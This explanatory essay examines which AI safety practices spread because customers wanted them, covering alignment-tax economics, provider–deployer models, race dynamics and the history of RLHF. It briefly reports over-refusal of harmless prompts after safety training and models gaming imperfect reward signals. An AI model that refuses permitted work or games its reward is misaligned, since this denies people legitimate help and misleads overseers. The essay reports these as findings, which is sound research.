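# AI safety practices that spread because customers wanted them

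## What it means for customers to want a safety practice

An AI safety practice is anything a company does to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as training a model to decline dangerous requests, filtering its output or recording its actions. Many of these practices cost money without bringing any in, and companies adopt them slowly or only when the law requires it. Others spread quickly because the people paying for AI already wanted them for their own reasons. For example, a bank may record what its chatbot tells customers to satisfy its auditors, without considering AI risk at all.

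OpenAI's early products include an example of each. To make InstructGPT, the company took GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives, and trained it further on human judgements of which answers were better. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred the result to models of similar size without this training, and human raters on average preferred even a small version, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the original with 175 billion. DALL·E 2, the company's image generator, launched with restrictions tight enough to block some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and won more users. Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), gives both examples in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* and grants that the second is "only correlation", since the products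 differed in other ways too. The InstructGPT preference figures leave out content restrictions, so they are evidence that customers liked a model that tried to help them, but not that customers would like one that turns some of them away.

### Who the customer is, and who bears the harm

"Customer" covers at least four parties in this market, and they worry about different things.

Consumers worry about their own conversations. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and had them choose between hypothetical subscription plans. The users valued keeping human reviewers out of their chats nearly four times as much as keeping the chats out of model training.

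The usual harm to software developers is lost hours. The programmers' forum Stack Overflow received more than 49,000 responses to its 2025 survey, according to its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), and the most common complaint about AI tools was code that is almost right. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 66% chose this complaint, and that 46% distrust the accuracy of AI tools while 33% trust it. People in that position will want a trace, a step-by-step record of one run of an AI application, including its calls to the model and the tools it used.

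A business deployer builds someone else's model into its own product or internal work. The company that trained the model and sells access to it is the provider. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) imagines a travel agency whose customer chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. In Tsoy's basic model, deployers bear the whole cost of such accidents because a provider does not fully control how others adapt and use its model. Deployers therefore have reason to want brand safety, which means keeping the company's name away from content that would embarrass it. They also have reason to want audit logs, which record who did what with a system and when, for later inspection. They may also want zero data retention (ZDR), a contract option that requires the provider to discard prompts and answers once it has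 processed a request. Audit logging can conflict with ZDR because logs have to be retained.

Governments also buy AI, and their demands do not always favour safety. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, circulated draft contract terms. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the terms would bar vendors from using government data to train models for anyone else and require them to safeguard that data and report incidents. But GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* also said a system "must not refuse" a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Refusals, where a model declines to do what the user asked, are among the most common safeguards providers build, and this very large customer wanted fewer of them. GSA released a revised clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed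 AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that it kept the data safeguards and dropped an earlier demand for a licence covering "any lawful Government purpose".

Some harms fall on none of these four. An externality is a harm or benefit to someone who is neither buyer nor seller. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in economies. Someone who loses savings to a scam that a stranger wrote with a chatbot, for example, has no contract with the provider and no subscription to cancel. Customers will press for protection against such harm only to the extent that it also hurts them, such as through a lawsuit or news coverage. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, the externality that most concerns safety researchers.

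### Taxes and windfalls

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the other extreme, the aligned version has lost all its performance. Leike divides the tax into performance, development effort and time. Kokotajlo (2020) had already made nearly the same distinctions in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking whether a safe system could compete on performance, cost and date.

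A *performance tax* is a loss of ability. Leike would measure it by the extra computing needed to win the ability back. If the aligned model matches the old one only when it writes two answers to every question and keeps the better, it does twice the work, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of tasks, it writes three extra answers on each of those, and the tax is 30%. (Leike's own figure for this case is 40%, which counts all four.)

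Researchers more often report the loss in test scores. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 65.5 on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. An existing method of safety training lowered the average to 61.5, and their own method lowered it to 64.8. For a model twice the size, the three figures were 73.4, 68.7 and 73.8, so their method did not lower the larger model's average. But such averages can miss other losses. The smaller model originally refused about 5% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After their safety training it refused 48%, and adding harmless examples to the training reduced that only to 22%. Those refusals would be a problem for a pharmacy whose customers ask innocent questions about overdoses, however well the model did at mathematics.

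A *development tax* is the money and labour that go into alignment. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so the same work would be between 0.5 and 2% of the development cost of a model ten times as expensive. However, Leike expects companies to spend more on aligning a bigger model.

The *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay that alignment work adds before a model is deployed. OpenAI took about nine months to do alignment training for GPT-3, and later about three months when it could reuse code and data. If customers would have paid $10 million a month for the unaligned model, the delay costs $90 million in the first case and $30 million in the second. Leike warns against assuming the delay will keep shrinking, because more capable models will eventually need techniques that are not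 yet routine.

All three matter commercially because customers can switch to a competitor. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for models that businesses use through an API, where switching is easy. He could imagine a tenfold or even hundredfold tax being bearable for AI that does alignment research inside a lab and doesn't compete for customers.

The alignment tax can also be negative. An alignment windfall is a safety measure that raises the company's profit in the short term, say within a year. *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives training on human preferences as its leading example, and quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that such training made large models more capable but made models under about ten billion parameters less capable. One commenter objected that this training rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness, and doubted that capability would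 have suffered at all if raters had rewarded only helpfulness. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since the combined training can raise profit overall even if its safety component lowers it. But companies wouldn't necessarily separate the two, and much of the case for seeking out windfalls depends on companies keeping them together.

### How far a practice has got

People who say that the industry "has adopted" a safety practice may mean that it is published, offered, on by default or used. Strictly, adoption means use.

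Publications are the easiest evidence to count and the least informative. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It puts 39% under better use of human feedback and none under controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. As the paper acknowledges, the count misses methods that companies use but don't publish. It also includes methods that may never have reached a product. Even a working tool may not be offered to customers, as when OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT's text and then withheld it.

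When a provider offers a safety practice, this shows that it expects some customers to want the practice, but not how many will take it up. More than 80% of the users in Zou's survey were concerned about what happens to their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Defaults reach far more people but are weaker evidence of what those people want. About 60% of the same users did not know whether their assistant trains on their chats, so they are unlikely to have chosen their current setting.

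Whether customers are using a safety practice just because it is on by default depends on the practice. A content filter works as long as they leave it on, but most of the benefit of an audit log comes only when somebody reads it. A company can keep logs for years and satisfy every auditor without ever noticing what its AI agents have been doing.

### Telling demand from its neighbours

Delaney and colleagues name three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness. They left out the values of staff and founders because they could not tell how those values would translate into research choices, though they noted that all three companies began with the reduction of large-scale AI risk among their aims. It is also hard to infer a company's motive from a safeguard, because customer demand, law, fear of scandal and the developers' own convictions can all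 produce the same one.

If a practice spread before any law required it, and also in countries where no law does, regulation probably explains little of its spread, though companies do prepare for laws they see coming. Customers give better evidence that they want a safeguard when they pay extra for it, write it into contracts or leave a provider that lacks it. A company shows most clearly that it believes in a safeguard when it keeps one that loses it sales. DALL·E 2's restrictions might be an example, but fear of scandal would explain them equally well.

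Customer demand for a safety practice often can't be cleanly separated from other pressures. A bank may ask its provider for audit logs because a regulator requires the bank to keep records, so what the provider sees as customer demand originates in law. Similarly, an airline may want content filters because it fears scandal. Corporate environmental practice is an earlier parallel. In *Why companies go green*, Bansal and Roth (2000) studied 53 firms in Britain and Japan and identified three motives: competitiveness, legitimation (roughly, being seen to meet society's rules and norms) and a sense of ecological responsibility. For most AI safeguards, the useful question is how much of the practice would survive if customers stopped caring about it.

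### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory shows what profit-seeking firms would do under stated assumptions. It can show that an incentive points the wrong way, but not how strong the incentive is in a market that fits those assumptions badly. Case histories cover one practice at a time and give the order of events and sometimes the reasons people gave at the time. Experiments can isolate a cause, but their conditions are somewhat artificial. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes one in which people bid close to the theoretically optimal amount for a privacy label, but the label guaranteed that no leak would occur, which few real labels could do. Surveys cheaply record what many people say. Zou cautions that the survey's dollar values come from hypothetical choices and are not market prices, so data on actual purchases, where it exists, deserves more weight.

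Another problem with case histories is that writers tend to pick them for how they ended. Content filters, audit logs, data controls and debugging tools attract attention in this debate because they spread. Buyers wanted all of them, but that does not show that demand made them spread. As Geddes (1990) explains in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, looking only at successes gives half the necessary information. One also has to check whether the practices that failed to spread lacked buyers who wanted them.

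Geddes's example comes from development economics. Scholars had studied fast-growing countries such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, whose governments tightly controlled trade unions, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. The East Asian data seems to support this, since repression statistically accounts for 56% of the variation in growth there. When Geddes added slow-growing countries from across the developing world, the share fell to 7% and the relationship turned slightly negative, because many governments had repressed their workers without achieving growth. Geddes claimed only that the successful cases could not support the theory, not that it was false, since other factors might be masking a real effect.

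The distortion also affects studies of how ideas spread. In *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, Denrell and Kovács (2015) tracked 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* archive in 1990 or later. Only about 3% ever reached ten mentions in a year. When they analysed only words that had once been popular, they overestimated how much a rise in popularity leads to a further rise, and underestimated how much competition limits popularity. Denrell had seen consultants on "best practices" make the same kind of selection. One said they hadn't looked at failures because they were interested in success (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004).

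A history of content filters, however detailed, cannot establish that customer demand is enough to make a safeguard spread. Testing that claim requires failures, particularly safeguards that customers wanted and still did not get. Successes can test a different claim, that nothing spreads without demand, because one widely used safeguard that no customer asked for would disprove it. Choosing the failures also takes judgement. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, observes that disputes about such bias often depend on which frame of comparison is appropriate. Denrell and Kovács included misspellings in their sample because they did not trust themselves to decide in hindsight which words might have caught on. The equivalent for safety practices would be to count every proposal anyone ever posted, but most of those never worked. Proposals that worked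 technically but found no buyers are a more informative comparison.

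## What economic theory predicts about safety and profit

A company that cares only about profit will pay for safety if accidents cost it money. How much it pays depends on who bears the cost of an accident and who gains when a model gets safer. In the AI market, these are often different companies. Tsoy, who gave the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice, models the problem with one company that provides the AI model and several competing companies that deploy it.

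### One provider and several deployers

First, the provider decides how much safety training to do. Each deployer then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the AI model, and after that decides how much safety training to add for its own product. Finally, the deployers compete by choosing how much to sell. Each company foresees the later steps, so solving the economic model means working backwards from sales.

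Safety enters through what it costs a deployer to produce one unit of its product:

unit cost = *a* + *b*/*n*^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety training data behind the product, *b* is the accident cost that more data can reduce, and β sets how quickly data reduces it. The remainder, *a*, is the cost of production and of any accidents that training cannot prevent. The formula follows scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2 and β is 0.5. One unit of data gives a cost of 0.4, four units bring it down to 0.3, and sixteen units bring it down to 0.25. The cost stays above 0.2 however much data is added.

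Either the deployer or the provider can supply the data. A deployer's own data fits its task better, so the same amount helps that deployer more, but the provider's data helps every deployer.

Customers treat the deployers' products as partial substitutes. Tsoy measures substitutability from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. With two deployers and a substitutability of 0.5, each deployer sells each consumer

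(1.5 − 2 × its own cost + 0.5 × its rival's cost) / 3.75

units, and its profit per consumer is the square of that number. (On this scale no consumer would pay more than 1 for a unit, and a deployer's cost includes the provider's fee.)

If both deployers have a unit cost of 0.4, each sells 0.24 units and earns 0.0576 per consumer. If one of them cuts its cost to 0.3 through safety work, it earns 0.0860 and its rival's profit falls to 0.0514. The first deployer gains 0.0284, but the industry gains only 0.0222 because the rival loses 0.0062 as business moves to the first deployer.

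That difference can lead both deployers to spend more on safety than is good for their profits. Suppose the safety work costs 0.025 per consumer. The first deployer does the work because it gains 0.0284, which is more than the cost. Its rival then does the same, because the work raises its profit before that cost from 0.0514 to 0.0784, a gain of 0.0270. After paying for the work, each earns 0.0534, less than the 0.0576 they started with.

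The price falls from 0.64 to 0.58, and customers gain nearly four times what the two deployers lose. So although Tsoy finds that competing deployers invest more than would maximise industry profit, their investment isn't necessarily too high once customers are counted. Tsoy also calculates the investment that would maximise market welfare, meaning profits plus what customers gain from the product. With two deployers, a substitutability of 0.5 and β at 0.5, the formulas put safety data about 21% above the level that is best for industry profit and about 17% below the level that is best for market welfare. At that substitutability, it would take eight deployers for competition to push investment above the welfare level.

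More competition can also reduce the amount of safety data each deployer aims for, because each one sells less and so gains less from a lower unit cost. On the same assumptions, going from two deployers to eight cuts that amount by more than a third.

### Why the provider may invest too little

In the main version of the model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly. It benefits from safety work only because deployers will pay more for an AI model that saves them money. Suppose some extra training would cost the provider $600,000 and save each of ten deployers $100,000 on their own safety work. The training is worth doing, since it saves $1 million in total. But if the provider can bargain for only half of what each deployer saves, it collects $500,000 and loses $100,000.

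The deployers would be better off paying for the training together. They don't, because each one bargains separately and only after the provider has decided whether to spend the money. By then, what the provider spent has no effect on the fee.

Tsoy says only that the provider *may* invest too little. In some cases it would invest more than is best for industry profit, because competing deployers value cost savings more than the industry as a whole does, and a provider with enough bargaining power can charge them for that extra value.

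When the provider does more safety work, the finished product may still be no safer. Each deployer aims for a certain total amount of safety data and supplies whatever the provider hasn't. Until the provider alone exceeds that total, its extra work only replaces work the deployers would have done.

### What minimum safety rules change

A regulator could set a minimum standard for deployers' finished products or for the provider's model. In Tsoy's model, a minimum for finished products changes nothing if deployers already exceed it. A stricter standard makes deployers add data, and the provider may also invest more because its work now saves deployers more money.

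If the minimum applies to the provider's model instead, deployers respond by cutting their own safety training. The finished product gets safer only if the provider's minimum provides more safety than the total deployers were already aiming for. A moderate rule can still raise industry profit, because it makes the provider do work that deployers would have been willing to fund together. If either rule is too strict, deployers may give up on AI or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement.

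*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches the more worrying conclusion that a weak rule applying only to deployers can make products less safe. A simplified version of the paper's model shows how. A provider brings an AI model to some level of safety, and one deployer raises it further. Revenue grows with the final level, the two companies split it equally, and each has a cost equal to the square of the safety it contributes. If the final level is *s* and the provider contributes *p*, the provider's profit is *s* − *p*² and the deployer's is *s* − (*s* − *p*)².

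| Rule | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product at least 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Provider at least 0.6, final product at least 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When the law requires a safety level of 0.9 only from the deployer, the provider can contribute nothing and the product will still reach 0.9. The provider takes half the revenue, and the deployer bears the whole cost. When the law sets a minimum for both, neither can leave the work to the other, and both earn more than they did without a rule.

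Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. When the companies negotiate seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, they agree how to split the revenue before anyone does safety work, so the provider can do less of it without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider negotiates afterwards, and deployers will pay less for a model that leaves them more to do. A provider that sets its prices after training a model is closer to Tsoy's case, while one with a long-term revenue-sharing deal is closer to Laufer and colleagues'.

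### What the model leaves out

Tsoy's cost formula suits errors that are frequent and fairly cheap. If a travel agency's chatbot keeps misquoting refund terms, the agency can learn what the errors cost and how much more training would reduce them. It can't learn either of these things about a catastrophe that has never happened, and Tsoy leaves such risks out.

The model also assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful to the deployer. Deployers train towards the balance of safety and usefulness that costs them least, and more data gets them closer to it. So "safety" in this model means something that saves deployers money. This definition fits a filter against embarrassing output, but the model cannot predict demand for a safeguard that drives customers away.

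Tsoy shows in an extension that sparing the provider from liability may matter less than it seems. If a court moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and safety investment stays the same. But adding new liability raises safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents in question. Otherwise it can lower safety investment, because AI becomes less profitable and companies have less reason to invest in it.

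### Why markets undersupply safety

In Tsoy's model, deployers know what accidents will cost them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines what happens when AI buyers know much less and much of the harm falls on others. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

A standard result in the economics of product safety is that if buyers know how dangerous each product is, they will pay less for the dangerous ones or avoid them, and companies will make their products safer to keep the business. But a buyer can't inspect a complex AI model for safety, just as an airline passenger can't inspect the plane's software. Buyers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but that exposes them and everyone else to the accidents in the meantime, and some harms are irreversible. The companies may not know how safe their models are either,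 since they can't test every possible input. An overconfident company will underinvest in safety even if its customers would pay for more.

Better information would not solve the problem of externalities. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the software is biased, it harms defendants, who didn't buy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The victims are not the AI company's customers and may not know which company's model someone used.

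Tsoy's formula for deployers' investment gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If deployers pay for only a quarter of the harm that training could prevent, and β is 0.5, they will aim for about 40% of the safety data they would want if they paid for all of it. Liability law can make them pay for more, but Askell and colleagues point out that it works badly when many people each suffer a small harm or when the damage is more than the company could pay. For example, a company that would go bankrupt after a $10 billion disaster has no further financial reason to avoid a $100 billion one.

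Competition can make both problems worse. If being first is valuable, a company that cuts its safety work to move faster pressures its rivals to do the same. Askell and colleagues ask why pharmaceutical companies don't race to the bottom, since they also gain from reaching the market early. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

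The three authors describe their analysis as a pessimistic case. It assumes that companies care only about profit, which the authors don't believe, and that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They note that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

### The case for seeking windfalls

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the alignment tax describes two ways to deal with it, a distinction it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One is to get companies to accept the tax, by persuading them or helping them coordinate. The other is to do research that reduces it. People who look for alignment windfalls hope to push the tax below zero, so that companies adopt the safer method without persuasion. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* makes this case to policymakers and investors who associate safety with compliance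 costs and lost market share, and argues that alignment research is probably a key to staying competitive.

The usual example is preference training, but James Brady, head of engineering at Elicit, offers one from his own company. Elicit makes an AI research assistant, so Brady has a stake in people believing that its approach is both safer and better. The company's method, called factored cognition, breaks a hard question into smaller ones that are easier to check. For instance, Elicit might split the question of whether a study was double-blind into a series: whether the participants were blinded, whether there was a placebo, which paragraphs mention placebos, and whether a particular paragraph says there was one. A user can check the last answer against the text. Brady wants other companies to copy the approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe".

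Elicit is a good test case because its first intended users were professional researchers, who care a lot about careful reasoning and so have a reason to pay for answers they can check. Demand from researchers would be much weaker evidence about people who want a quick answer and will never look at the source. Brady also presents Elicit as something that could prove the idea, which it will do only if the method keeps up with systems that answer hard questions in one go.

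The broader case depends on several claims, and the best supported is that companies will adopt safety work that pays. In the worked example, both deployers adopt it even though they end up poorer. Stopping would also be hard, because once both have cut their costs, either one would lose 0.0270 per consumer by dropping the safety work.

It is less clear that researchers can find profitable safety measures that companies would otherwise miss. If a measure would raise profit within a year, companies already have good reason to look for it, so outside research might only bring it forward by a few months. Researchers can probably add more when a measure would help many companies but no single one would gain enough to pay for developing it. Tsoy's provider is often in that position.

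The claim that profitable measures also reduce the most serious risks is the weakest. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* distinguishes the average effect of alignment work on a product from the extra difficulty of making a very powerful AI safe. Alignment work could make today's products more useful on average even if a safe version of that future AI were still harder to build than a dangerous one. A company could then profit from every alignment project it chose to do and still face a large alignment tax on the most important project.

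Even a real improvement in safety can increase total harm if people respond by using AI more. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that safety research makes AI better at doing what people want, so companies deploy it more, including systems they wrongly believe to be safe. If a tool makes a third fewer errors per task and people use it twice as much, the total number of errors rises by a third. That increase may be acceptable for everyday mistakes, since people also get twice the use out of the tool, but it is harder to justify if the remaining errors include rare disasters.

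### The case that optional safety work backfires

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research can make a catastrophe more likely. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes one.) Without regulation, safety work is optional, so cautious labs adopt it and slow down while reckless labs ignore it and get ahead. Their lead then grows, because more capable models attract more investment and help to build their successors. The lead therefore goes to a more reckless lab than it would have without the research. The essay recommends moving money and people from research into policy, so that the same rules slow every lab.

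The premise that safety work is optional largely holds in the United States. Forlini (2026) reported in *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies can choose whether to take part in the government's vetting of new models. In September 2026 six large AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. But even a reckless lab has no reason to turn down a safety measure that makes its product sell better, so the premise that only cautious labs will adopt a measure fails for such windfalls. The essay's argument applies to safety work that costs money.

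The essay calls the premise that caution slows a lab down "perhaps the weakest". Testing takes time and computing power, and a lab that fails its own tests may have to retrain the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states flatly that developing human-level AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. But delays can shrink with practice, as they did for OpenAI's alignment training. Some businesses may also prefer a safer lab because they worry about data leaks, and their business would give that lab more money for research. The essay grants this but notes that what worries a business may have little to do with catastrophic risk. It also describes a customer punishing caution. After Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products.

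The claim that a small lead grows into a large one is plausible but unproven. According to the essay, the top labs have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, but that is likely to change as AI takes over more of AI research.

The total risk of an AI catastrophe depends on all the labs, not only the one in front. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. A catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if all three race at full speed. Gan takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer it as an estimate.

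When one of Gan's three labs almost stops its capability research, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on that research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the three would achieve by all slowing down together. The cautious lab is at a commercial disadvantage, because in this model a lab that arrives a year after two evenly matched rivals has about a 17% chance of winning the market, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. However, this penalty is an assumption that Gan chose so that the labs would race at the assumed speed.

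Gan's model also partly tests whether better safety research raises risk overall. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed. But because each step is now less dangerous, the labs increase the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain from better safety research, so the research still reduced risk overall. However, all labs in the model benefit equally from the research. The model doesn't cover research that only some labs use, which is the essay's subject.

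The essay also assumes that reckless labs ignore what cautious ones do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a two-player race in which a safe move advanced them one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or drawing. The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to play unsafe just after their opponent had, which suggests that caution can spread as well as recklessness. The effect of falling behind, the paper's title finding, was less reliable and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a real lab puts other people at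 risk.

Companies might also slow down without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose danger depends on how far their capabilities are ahead of safety research. The model has a stable outcome in which the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety, and another in which every firm races at full speed. In the model, faster safety research doesn't guarantee that firms will slow down, even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. But the essay is too quick to assume that they won't.

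The essay's remedy may also need to go further than safety standards. When every lab in Gan's model has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs take the difference from their customers and put even more into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Leaving the safety share at 5% and holding all three labs to the slow pace that would be best for them jointly lowers the risk to 6%. Gan's model leaves out the business that real companies would lose by neglecting their customers, so the first result probably overstates how much they would speed up. Still, the essay's plan depends on a law that requires more safety work also slowing companies down, which it won't necessarily do.

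## Case histories: preference training and content filters

Preference training, technically called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the usual example of an alignment windfall, and it began as safety research. It suits goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. If a programmer writes a rough formula for good scrambling, the robot will often score well on it without doing what anyone wanted. The paper connects this problem to a wider worry that the objectives of AI systems won't match human values.

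Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a program using people's choices instead of a formula. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the clip they preferred. One program learned to predict their choices, and a second learned to behave in ways that the first predicted people would prefer. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

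The low cost of preference training was important. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He hoped a working version would encourage people to fix the method's deeper weaknesses, such as its reliance on people being able to tell whether an AI's work is good. OpenAI's team finished a first version for language models in 2019 and refined it until it seemed ready for products.

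### How preference training works

GPT-3 continues a text, which is often not what a customer wants. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike says that if you ask it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might explain the theories of gravity and relativity, as if it were filling in a random web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

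First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some they wrote themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A separate model, called the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any answer a score. If answers A and B score *r*(A) and *r*(B), the estimated chance that a person prefers A is

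1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the scores are equal, the estimated chance that a contractor ranks A higher is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and at two points it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these estimates fit the contractors' rankings as closely as possible.

Third, the main model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read these answers, so a limited amount of human judgement could guide a lot of training. But a reward model only approximates what people want, and too much training on its scores can produce badly written answers that still score well. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model drifted from the version that had learned from written examples.

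### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

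These raters were contractors, but they judged responses to prompts that customers had submitted. A second group of contractors, who had not helped train the model, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step reduced the losses without making raters like the model less, but some remained. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) warns that techniques that reduce performance in this way are "less likely to be adopted in practice". Customers had little reason to care about these losses, because the standard tests mostly measure classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers used the models for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

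The safety gains were smaller than the gains in helpfulness. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but did no better without that instruction. When prompted for toxic text, it produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. These results are partly due to OpenAI's instructions to the contractors who supplied the training data, which were to put helpfulness first even when a user requested something harmful. OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. It acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem.

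In January 2022, after more than a year of testing with customers, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for businesses and developers. It was the first time the company had put its alignment research into a product.

### Whether companies would have found it anyway

ChatGPT brought preference training to the general public in November 2022, and by one estimate had 100 million monthly users two months later. Preference training is weaker evidence for seeking out windfalls if companies would soon have adopted it without help from safety researchers.

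Christiano thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an easy-to-use chatbot released when few people knew how good language models had become. He expects ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own preference training by then. The only other lab that had was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

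OpenAI released a model trained on highly rated answers, then a successor trained with a reward model. Christiano saw only a modest improvement, and other commenters pointed out that the successor may also have had different training data, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The commenter's evidence suggests that demand alone was slow to produce the method, though it spread quickly once OpenAI had shown that it worked. If safety researchers deserve credit for the method, they also deserve some blame for speeding up AI development. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano accepted this as a plausible share of a very large total, and guessed that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

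### What replaced it

Parts of InstructGPT's recipe survive, but developers have changed each step, as Lambert (2026) describes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Many now use AI feedback in place of human rankings. In one version, Constitutional AI, an AI model compares answers using a written set of principles. This saves labour, but *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that somebody then has to audit the principles instead of overseeing the human raters. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the main model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Lambert estimates that it achieves at least about 80% of the final performance at far lower cost.

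The largest change is that much of the training no longer involves preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model credit when a math answer is correct or a program passes its tests. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this is now the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents. For tasks without a single correct answer, developers use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric breaks answer quality into separate criteria, and an AI judge scores the answer on each one.

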